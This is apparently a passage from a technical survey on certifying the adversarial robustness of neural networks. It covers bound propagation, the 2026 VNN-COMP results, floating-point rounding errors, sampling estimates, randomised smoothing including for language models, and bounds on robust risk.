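A verifier either proves that the input is stable, finds a counterexample, or leaves the input undecided. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the classifier on it. Counterexamples often come from an attack, a search that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that lowers the margin while staying inside the neighbourhood.

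A loose bound can leave an input undecided, but it cannot produce a false proof, because a valid lower bound never exceeds the smallest margin. At x = 0.62 the smallest margin was 0.07, but the interval method gave a bound of −0.03, so it failed to prove that the input is stable. At x = 0.52 the smallest margin is −0.03, so every valid lower bound is −0.03 or less, and none can prove that the input is stable. Bound propagation without splitting is therefore sound, meaning that it never certifies an unstable input, but incomplete, meaning that it would leave some inputs undecided even with unlimited time.

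The undecided share can be large. On a CIFAR-10 network at a Euclidean radius of 0.141, Murray certified 46.1% of test images with a global Lipschitz constant, and attacks changed the prediction for at least 33.4%, leaving 20.5% undecided.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

For the 2026 competition, one of the organisers trained six convolutional networks to be easy to certify. The organiser then ran α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner, on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report these results, measuring radii in the ℓ∞ norm. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

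| Data and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

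At radius 2/255 the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but the difference may be due only to the time limit. If every image that timed out were stable, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. If at least a quarter of the standard network's timed-out images are stable, its true score is above Zhang and Sun's cap of 67.49%.

The competition had 13 tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), recorded 8 teams the year before. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Some older problems have become easy. Problems from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, originally took from seconds to days each to verify.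 In this competition, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of about two minutes per problem, often in a few seconds.

The value of branch and bound depends on the problem. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then linear bound propagation without splitting. It settled 149 of 150 problems about malware classifiers. On two CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters it found 33 counterexamples but no proofs, while α,β-CROWN found the same number of counterexamples and 127 proofs. (The benchmark's designers had removed the images that linear bounds alone could certify, so the contrast is sharper than it would be on a random sample.)

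The number of parameters in a network does not reliably indicate how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, it proved only 123 of 200 cases at radius 1/255, with 100 seconds allowed for each case.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. ACT may use a better method, but the competition can't confirm this because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, and a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The designers of this benchmark had removed most of the images for which an attack could find a counterexample. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

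Lipschitz certificates are much faster to compute. Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to about three minutes per network. Its guarantees use the Euclidean norm, so they are not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ guarantees in the table above. The largest ℓ∞ box inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.141 around a CIFAR-10 image allows each pixel value to change by only about 0.65/255, about a third of the smallest CIFAR-10 radius in the table.

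### Rounding errors

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, and rounding can change the predicted class. For example, a program might compute the score x − 0.5 as (x + 1,000,000) − 1,000,000.5, which is equal in exact arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so at x = 0.48 the first sum rounds to 1,000,000.5. The score becomes 0 instead of −0.02, and the classifier outputs 1. A correct real-number proof that the prediction at 0.45 is stable within radius 0.04 would therefore not hold for this program.

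Murray used a similar trick against a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Adding one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network, and cancelling it in the output layer, lowered accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of them an attack found an image within that radius that the running network classified differently. For a CIFAR-10 network, the attack refuted 7.9% of the certificates (370).

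Without this sabotage, the same search found no false certificates for test images at the usual radii. False certificates existed for specially constructed inputs, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The practical danger therefore seems small for ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, although a certifier that assumes real arithmetic cannot distinguish them from the sabotaged ones.

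The certifier's own arithmetic can also go wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with two tiny weights for which an earlier, unverified certifier computed a Lipschitz constant of 0. That constant would certify any input with a positive margin at every radius, even though the network changes its prediction at zero. The verified certifier uses exact fractions and obtains a safe constant of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹². However, preparing a CIFAR-10 network this way takes tens of hours, and exact fractions in the certifier don't account for rounding when the network itself runs.

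Murray handles both sources of error. Rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the running network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray instead keeps the constant K_j of the real-number network and adds an allowance for rounding. An input passes if, for every rival class j,

m_j(x) − K_j·r − (E_x + E_r) > 0,

where m_j(x) is the margin the running network computes, E_x bounds its rounding error at x, and E_r bounds the error at any neighbour within r. Two allowances are necessary because the proof goes from the computed margin at x to the real one, then to the real margin at x′, and finally to the computed margin at x′. The error bounds come from following the network layer by layer, adding each layer's new rounding error to the amplified error from the previous layer. Before deployment, one can tighten them by running the network in 64-bit arithmetic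 as well and measuring the difference.

The table shows how much this reduces certified accuracy for 32-bit networks. GPUPoly is a bound-propagation verifier that adds an allowance for rounding error at each step of its analysis.

| Data and Euclidean radius | Murray, real numbers | Murray, 32-bit | Murray, 32-bit with measurements | GPUPoly, real numbers | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
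| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The comparison gives GPUPoly an advantage because it had to certify only the smaller ℓ∞ box inside each Euclidean ball, and its 32-bit column leaves out some of the rounding error. GPUPoly's allowances for rounding error multiply through the depth and width of the network, whereas Murray's are combined into a single term subtracted from the margin.

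Murray's method still loses a lot on CIFAR-10 because the allowance grows with the length of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 inputs are about 200 times as long as the radius. A network with the same architecture for handwritten characters, where the ratio is 35, lost only about one percentage point. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and it doesn't yet cover special hardware routines that round differently. Murray's theorems have machine-checked proofs, but the program that applies them has no such proof.

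Another fix is to translate the network into ordinary code and use a general-purpose program verifier that models floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested this approach on 912 problems. The verifier ESBMC solved 162 correctly and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another verifier, CBMC, solved 371 correctly but reported false counterexamples for 121 others.

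Rounding also affects what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the allowed neighbourhood, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the neighbourhood. If the network's output misses the condition for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

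## Estimating consistency by sampling

Sampling needs only a classifier's outputs, whereas deterministic verifiers need the network's weights and may run out of time on large networks. To sample, one draws random neighbours of an input x, runs the classifier on them and counts the predicted classes. One procedure uses these counts to estimate the share of neighbours that the unmodified classifier assigns to a different class from x. Another, randomised smoothing, replaces the classifier with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of x and proves that the vote can't change within some radius.

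### The share of neighbours that change class

Given a probability distribution over the neighbourhood of x, such as the uniform distribution on a ball, the change rate q is the probability that a neighbour drawn from it receives a different class from x. In *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) call a network probabilistically robust at a correctly classified input if noise changes the class with probability at most a small tolerance ε. Stability is stricter because it allows no changes in the neighbourhood.

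Suppose n independent draws produce no change. If the change rate is q, this happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that probability equal to α and solving for q gives an upper bound with confidence 1 − α:

q ≤ 1 − α^(1/n).

With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, if no draw produces a change, the change rate is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to any number of changes k. It is the change rate at which k or fewer changes in n draws would have probability α. One change in 1,000 draws raises the bound to 0.47% and proves that the input is unstable.

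An input with a low change rate can still have rare neighbours of another class. In the threshold example at radius 0.05, the input 0.5499 has neighbours from 0.4999 to 0.5999, and only those below 0.50 change class. The change rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 draws miss all of these neighbours 37% of the time. When that happens, the 0.3% upper bound on the change rate is correct even though the input is unstable.

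In high dimensions, random changes can move a classifier's score far less than deliberate ones. Suppose a linear score gives equal weight to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and each value varies independently and uniformly within r of its original. An attacker can move the score the most by lowering every value by r. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move it about 1/96 as far. If half the attacker's movement is enough to flip the class, the attack succeeds, but Hoeffding's inequality (a limit on how far sums of independent variables stray from their mean) puts the change rate below 10⁻¹⁶⁶, too low for any feasible number of random draws to find the attack.

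Random noise may still be the right concern, for instance when a sensor is faulty. Anderson and Sojoudi prove that (2/ε)(ln(1/α) + 1) draws with no change in the prediction are enough to certify a change rate of at most ε, whatever the network's size and the noise distribution. For ε = 0.003 and α = 0.05, this comes to 2,664 draws, while the binomial calculation above needs about 1,000. On MNIST networks with ReLUs, their certified radii were about 7 to 44 times those of PROVEN, an earlier method that starts from worst-case bounds. However, each of these certificates covered only one randomly chosen rival class and did not rule out frequent switches to the others.

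### Very small change rates

If one neighbour in a hundred million changes class, plain sampling needs about a hundred million draws to find a single case. Multilevel splitting reaches such events through a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It uses the margin over the closest rival class, which falls to zero where the prediction changes:

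1. Draw N neighbours and compute the margin at each.
2. Find the level below which the lowest 10% of the margins lie, and keep those neighbours.
3. Copy the kept neighbours at random until there are N again. Then move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the neighbourhood or raises the margin above the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares kept at each stage.

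In the threshold example, the lowest tenth of the neighbours of 0.5499 lies below 0.5099, the lowest tenth of those lies below 0.5009, and a tenth of those lie below 0.50. Multiplying the three fractions gives the correct change rate, 0.1³ = 0.001, and each stage only requires sampling events that occur one time in ten.

Webb and colleagues tested this on a small collision-detection network with 500 properties that exact verifiers could settle. Counterexamples existed for 172 of the properties, and splitting found one for each. Plain sampling found none for eight of the 172, even with 10 billion samples per property. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

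A positive estimate comes with actual counterexamples, so it proves that the input is unstable, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the input is stable. If no neighbour changes class, the levels approach zero without reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stop when the running product falls below a cut-off, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. They acknowledge that counterexamples may be rarer than the cut-off, or even have probability zero, and that an attacker could still find them. The copies also remain partly correlated after their random steps, so the exact binomial bound no longer applies.

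Splitting is too slow to run on every input in a large sample. Li and colleagues, who use probabilistic programs to describe which inputs are meaningful, observe that at small radii the margins of random neighbours roughly follow a normal distribution. They can therefore estimate the change rate from the mean and standard deviation of a modest number of sampled margins. If the mean is five standard deviations above zero, the estimate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The approximation may be poor for very rare changes, so they use splitting to calibrate it.

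### A majority vote under noise

Randomised smoothing can rule out even the rare neighbours, but for a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define the smoothed classifier

g(x) = the most probable class of f(x + ε), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε adds an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ to every coordinate.

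Suppose f outputs class A with probability at least p > 1/2 on noisy copies of x. To certify g, we need the lowest probability that A could have at a shifted input x + δ. All we know about the region where f outputs A is that noise centred at x lands in it with probability at least p. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, the worst such region is a half-space facing away from the shift:

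{z : δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖₂ Φ⁻¹(p)},

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Noise centred at x + δ lands there with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This is above 1/2 whenever ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p), so A keeps its majority within a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof holds for any classifier f, including a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also show that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because f could be the worst-case half-space. The classifier in the threshold example is such a half-space. At x = 0.62 with σ = 0.1, noisy copies of x are classified as 1 with probability Φ(1.2) = 0.885, and the certified radius is 0.12, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

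For other classifiers, smoothing can change the prediction. The perfect classifier for the threshold example outputs 0 between 0.90 and 0.93. At 0.915 with σ = 0.1, it assigns class 0 to only 12% of noisy copies, so the vote outputs 1 with a certified radius of about 0.118. This certificate is valid for the vote, but the base classifier outputs 0 at 0.915.

### How many draws a radius takes

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They guess the majority class from 100 draws, then count how many draws in a fresh batch, usually of 100,000, receive that class. They use the Clopper–Pearson lower bound in place of p, and the procedure abstains if the bound is not above 1/2. If 9,900 of 10,000 draws receive class A, the lower bound at failure probability α = 0.001 is about 0.9866, which reduces the radius in the earlier example from 1.16 to 1.11.

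Even when all n draws return the same class, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), so the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). The table gives this cap for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Draws, all of one class | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

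At the bottom of the table, taking ten times as many draws raises the cap by only about 0.3. Doubling σ doubles every cap, but the stronger noise also hides more of the image, which makes the vote less accurate.

When there are many classes, one can also use the runner-up's probability. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). For p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.20 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.18, whereas the formula with p alone gives no certified radius because 0.45 is below 1/2. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that this version needs extra care because its confidence bounds involve several interdependent quantities.

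Using the smoothed classifier also takes sampling, though less. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per prediction with 100 draws, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 draws, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the true majority, but may be able to bring the vote close enough to a tie that the procedure abstains.

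### Which classifier, which changes, what confidence

| Procedure | Classifier | Changes to the input | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting changed predictions | The original | Random changes from the chosen distribution, with rare exceptions | 1 − α over the draws, for one input |
| Multilevel splitting | The original | The same | An estimate without an exact confidence bound |
| Randomised smoothing | The majority vote | Every change within the Euclidean radius | 1 − α over the draws, for one input |

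The failure probability applies to each input separately. With α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 inputs can produce up to ten invalid certificates on average, and a statement about the whole dataset needs a further confidence bound. The evaluator must also fix the number of draws in advance or use a method designed for early stopping. Repeating the procedure until an input passes raises the real failure probability above α.

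### Accuracy and cost in recent work

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached certified accuracies on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 19% at radius 2.0. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Within a Euclidean radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel value by its full range, or all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by about 0.66/255 each.

Later systems put a denoiser in front of the classifier, so that the classifier receives something closer to a clean image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. The table gives its certified accuracies on ImageNet with 10,000 draws and α = 0.001. Multiscale, an earlier method, also varies the noise from image to image.

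| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 for all images | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 for all images | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 or 1.0, Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| 0.5 or 1.0, Sun and colleagues | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The zero in the first row follows from the cap of 1.60 for 10,000 draws. It would remain zero with 100,000.

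Choosing σ separately for each input complicates certification. If a neighbour of x receives a different σ, it also receives a different vote, and the proof for x doesn't cover it. Sun and colleagues therefore choose σ with a second smoothed classifier and certify that this choice stays the same around x. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the two certificates share the failure probability. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.58 seconds on average, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing. The method mainly extends the range of radii that can be certified. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 did slightly better at every radius in the table up to 1.5, but it certified nothing at 2.0.

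Other work aims to reduce the computation that sampling requires. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, called the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean input in a single run. It then compares these predictions with sampled votes on held-out inputs to find how much to subtract to get a valid lower bound for most inputs. Counting every positive radius, certified accuracy was 70.26% on CIFAR-10 and 27.43% on TinyImageNet, compared with 70.88% and 27.98% for 10,000 draws per image. The surrogate saves enough computation to make up for its preparation after about 50,000 to 100,000 inputs. This rises to about 200,000 inputs when the comparison is with two methods that stop sampling early on easy inputs, which averaged 5,883 and 7,281 draws on CIFAR-10.

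The faster method has a weaker guarantee. The main experiments allow a total failure probability of 0.25, and for the surrogate this limit holds on average over random test inputs, not for each one. On TinyImageNet, where only 27.43% of images were correct and certified, the guarantee could hold even if most of those certificates were invalid. Park and colleagues also certify the vote, while the deployed system returns the surrogate's prediction. The two agree at x if the certificate is valid, but the surrogate may still predict a different class at a neighbour. The guarantee also assumes that inputs in use resemble those in the calibration set.

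*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a method that replaces most of the sampling with a formula and runs nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 81.0% certified accuracy at radius 3.0 in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But the formula treats the network as linear near each input, so these radii depend on the accuracy of that approximation, unlike radii computed from a binomial bound on counted votes.

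### Language models

Normally distributed noise can't be added to words, so text methods delete, mask or replace them instead. Suppose a method deletes each word independently with probability 0.9, and an attacker substitutes r words. With probability 0.9^r, the method deletes all the substituted words, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the majority's share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.9^r. If that share is at least 0.99, six substitutions can't change the result, because the share stays above one half: 0.99 − (1 − 0.9⁶) = 0.52. With seven substitutions, the bound falls to 0.47, which no longer guarantees a majority.

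Deleting 90% of a 20-word message leaves about two words, but a long article may remain recognisable after losing the same share. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) raise the deletion rate as texts get longer. They prove certificates that also cover insertions and deletions, which change the length and therefore the rate. They tested sentiment, spam and unreliable-news classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, using 1,000 draws to predict and 4,000 to certify. The average certified radius rose by more than 50% over earlier methods, while accuracy fell by 0 to 2%. The median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to roughly five more edits for a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000, because one more substitution can multiply the number of neighbours by almost ten million.

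Smoothing also works through an API (a service that returns only a model's outputs). *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certified ChatGPT-3.5 against word substitutions, using 1,000 altered versions of each text, at 95% confidence. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for film-review sentiment, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. These radii apply to a shortened text, after a language model has removed the less important words. The method also discards altered versions whose meaning seems to differ from the rest. Its theorem limits how far substitutions can move the vote over all the versions, but the reported radii use the vote over those that remain, and substitutions may change that vote by a different amount.

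Smoothing suits classification because it takes a vote among a fixed set of classes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends it to models that respond to images in free text by first sorting their responses into classes. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that smoothing also requires many runs of the model for each prompt, and that the vote can be poor if the model does badly on altered prompts.

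Zhou and colleagues instead certify three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters against random changes such as typos and new formatting. These changes can systematically shift a model's scores in one direction. If C bounds the average shift of a score and V bounds its variance, Chebyshev's inequality limits the total shift for one prompt to C + √(V/φ) with probability at least 1 − φ. At φ = 0.05, this limit is C plus about 4.5 standard deviations. Subtracting a suitable constant from the score reduces C with little downside. The guarantee applies to accidental changes and may not hold for a deliberately chosen prompt.

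For open-ended behaviour, researchers mostly estimate probabilities by counting outcomes in a sample. *Lumos* (2025) and *BEAVER* (2025) use Clopper–Pearson intervals for prompts drawn from a distribution, so the intervals describe average behaviour over many prompts, not stability around one prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harmful outputs are rare, the lower bound on their probability is often zero unless the sample is extremely large. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) uses 1,000 trials to compute upper bounds on how often language-model agents complete a task correctly. Another language model helps to judge each trial, and it agreed with human judges on 93% of 200 audited outcomes. A binomial bound accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes, and correcting one type of mistake found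 in the audit moved some of the bounds by up to 0.05.

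## Sorting inputs into stable, unstable and undecided

An attack can show that an input is unstable, and a certifier can show that an input is stable, but for some inputs neither succeeds. Running both on a sample therefore sorts its inputs into stable, unstable and undecided groups. If the true labels are known, the group sizes give lower and upper bounds on the robust risk, which is the probability that the classifier gives some input in the neighbourhood a class other than the true class of the centre.

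### The procedure

Fix the classifier and the neighbourhood. Then, for each input x in the sample:

1. Run an attack. If it finds a neighbour with a different predicted class, x is unstable.
2. If the attack fails, run a certifier. If it proves that no such neighbour exists, x is stable.
3. If the certifier fails too, x is undecided.

The attack runs first because it usually takes less computing time, and because no sound certifier can certify an unstable input. The attack and the certifier must test the same classifier. If the certificates come from randomised smoothing, for example, the attack has to change the majority vote, not just the base classifier's output. More computing time can move an input out of the undecided group but can't move one from stable to unstable.

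Attacking the certified inputs is also worthwhile, because an input classed as both stable and unstable exposes a fault in one of the programs. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* warns that certifiers often rely on power iteration, which approximates the norm of a matrix but doesn't guarantee soundness. Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early can give a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

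### Robust risk as a sum of two groups

The sorting itself needs no labels. With labels, the stable inputs divide into right and wrong, and

robust risk = P(unstable) + P(stable and wrong).

To prove this, take an input x with true class y, and recall that x belongs to its own neighbourhood. If x is unstable, the classifier predicts at least two classes in its neighbourhood. At most one of them is y, so some neighbour receives a class other than y. If x is stable, every neighbour receives the class f(x), so some neighbour receives a class other than y exactly when f(x) ≠ y.

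In the threshold example at radius 0.05, the unstable fraction is 0.10 and the stable but wrong inputs have probability 0.03, so the robust risk is 0.13. The ordinary error is 0.05. Li and colleagues get the same robust risk by adding the ordinary error to the probability of inputs that are right but unstable, which is 0.08. Inputs that are both unstable and wrong have probability 0.02, which the first sum includes in the unstable fraction and the second includes in the error.

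No such identity holds for the stricter definition that Diochnos and colleagues prefer, in which a neighbour counts as a failure only if its prediction differs from its own true label. Li and colleagues approximate that risk by adding a third term for correctly classified inputs that are close to a change in the true label but not to the decision boundary. In the threshold example this term is 0.12, and the total of 0.25 happens to be exact. But for the perfect classifier the formula gives 0.23, although the true value is 0 because every neighbour is classified correctly.

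### Bounds from a held-out sample

Suppose that someone sorts 10,000 held-out inputs with these results:

| Group | Inputs | Does some neighbour receive a class other than the true one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable and right | 7,000 | No |
| Stable and wrong | 500 | Yes |
| Unstable | 1,500 | Yes |
| Undecided, right at the centre | 1,000 | Unknown |

Between 2,000 and 3,000 inputs are failures, so the robust risk in the sample lies between 0.20 and 0.30. An undecided input that is wrong at the centre would count as a certain failure, since x is its own neighbour. The true robust accuracy is at least 70%, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, calls such a lower bound the certified robust accuracy. The attack gives an upper bound of 80%.

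To get from the sample to new inputs, one adds a margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, the true probability of an event exceeds its share in n independent draws by at most

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01 this is 0.015, so the robust risk is at most 0.315 with 99% confidence. The unstable fraction is between 0.15 and 0.25 in the sample, so by the same reasoning it is at most 0.265 on new inputs, with the same confidence.

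The undecided inputs widen the range by 0.10, far more than the margin of 0.015, so a better certifier would help more than extra data. If a longer run proved 600 of the undecided inputs stable, the upper bound would fall from 0.315 to 0.255. Running new verifiers on the same inputs doesn't weaken the confidence statement if the proofs are deterministic, because the margin applies to the true number of failures in the sample, which doesn't depend on how anyone finds them. But the classifier and the radius have to be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out data.

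Each certificate from randomised smoothing is invalid with probability up to α. If the whole certification procedure is also fixed in advance, adding α to the bound accounts for this. For α = 0.001, the bound rises from 0.315 to 0.316.

Bounding the ordinary error only requires counting the wrong predictions on labelled held-out data. These are the 500 that are stable and wrong, plus any of the 1,500 unstable inputs that are wrong at the centre. If there are 300 of those, the error is 0.08 in the sample and at most 0.095 on new inputs at 99% confidence. The attack and the certifier are used only to bound the robust risk and the unstable fraction.

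### Certified samples and future inputs

A stable sample doesn't prove that the next input will be stable. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) make this objection with an n-dimensional example. Half of the inputs have label 1 and sit at the 2ⁿ corners of a cube, with each corner equally likely. The other half have label 0 and lie farther out. A network that outputs 1 inside a slightly larger cube classifies all of these inputs correctly and is stable at every corner.

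Bastounis and colleagues then move k of the corners outward until they lie exactly on the network's decision boundary. The network still classifies them correctly, but an arbitrarily small change can flip the output. Each corner has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so a new input is unstable with probability q = k/2ⁿ⁺¹. The chance that all M training and validation inputs are stable is

(1 − q)^M.

They conclude that there is "no guarantee whatsoever" that a certificate remains valid for future samples, and that minimising the risk requires a certified dataset whose size grows exponentially with n.

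This is consistent with the held-out bound, since both rest on the same formula. If the unstable fraction q were 0.001, the chance that 10,000 inputs would all be stable would be about 0.00005. Solving (1 − q)^10,000 = 0.01 gives q ≈ 0.00046, so if all 10,000 are stable, the unstable fraction is at most 0.00046 with 99% confidence, whatever the dimension. An exponentially large sample is necessary only to detect exponentially rare instabilities, as with n = 30 and one moved corner, where q is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

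Bastounis and colleagues are right that a certified sample can't guarantee the stability of every future input, but it can limit how often instability occurs. That limit assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Someone who can choose the classifier's inputs could send it a moved corner every time.

The network in this construction doesn't depend on the sample, so its training inputs are as informative as held-out ones. Training inputs are usually less informative, because ordinary training fits the classifier to them and may make it unusually stable there. A bound based on them then needs an additional term.

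Another part of the theorem shows why accuracy on held-out data can't replace the sorting. If the network's cube passes exactly through the unmoved corners, the network makes no errors on training or validation data but is unstable at every input with label 1. When n is large, almost any small random change to such an input flips the output, so an attack would expose the instability immediately.

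*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that robustness cannot be certified at all, because only a constant classifier is stable everywhere. That premise rules out certifying every possible input, but not bounding the probability that an input is unstable.

### Choosing the radius after seeing the results

The Hoeffding margin covers one radius, chosen in advance. People may want to choose the radius after seeing the results, or to make a statement only about confident predictions. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that allows both. For each sampled input, the method records the distance to the nearest change of class and the classifier's confidence. For a radius ρ and a confidence level κ, a counterexample is an input with confidence at least κ and distance below ρ.

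The counterexamples for any pair (ρ, κ) fill a quarter-plane on a plot of the two numbers. These regions are simple enough for one sample to cover all of them at once. By Blohm and colleagues' formula, about 6,800 inputs are enough to guarantee with 99% confidence that every pair without a counterexample in the sample has a counterexample probability below 1%. For a single pair fixed in advance, about 460 inputs without a counterexample would be enough. The sample size does not depend on the input dimension or the network.

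The 1% is a share of all inputs, not of the confident ones. If only 5% of inputs reached confidence κ, up to a fifth of those could be counterexamples. Blohm and colleagues therefore also bound the probability of a confident prediction and divide the 1% by it. The distances can come from exact verification or from an attack. An attack may overestimate the distance, and then the guarantee covers only the instabilities that this attack would find.

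### How unstable the unstable inputs are

The three-way split does not distinguish between an input with one neighbour in a quadrillion that changes class and an input with one in ten. Li and colleagues capture this difference with a cumulative robustness function R(t), the probability that a random input has a change rate (the share of its neighbours that change class) of at most t.

They tested a classifier of handwritten characters on characters generated by a probabilistic program, which can supply as many new inputs as needed. For 800 characters, they estimated the change rates from the margins at 200 random neighbours each, and calibrated the estimates with multilevel splitting on 60 of the characters. The whole calculation took just under two hours on a desktop computer. Averaged over 30 repetitions, R(t) was 95.0% at t = 10⁻⁵, 86.4% at 10⁻¹⁰ and 73.5% at 10⁻¹⁵.

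More than a fifth of the characters therefore had estimated change rates between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵. In about two hours, plain sampling tested only 25 characters with 100,000 neighbours each, and it could estimate only the first of the three figures. For 800 inputs, the Hoeffding margin at 99% confidence is 5.4 percentage points, which doesn't include errors in the calibration or differences between generated and real handwriting.

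### Rejecting inputs without a certificate

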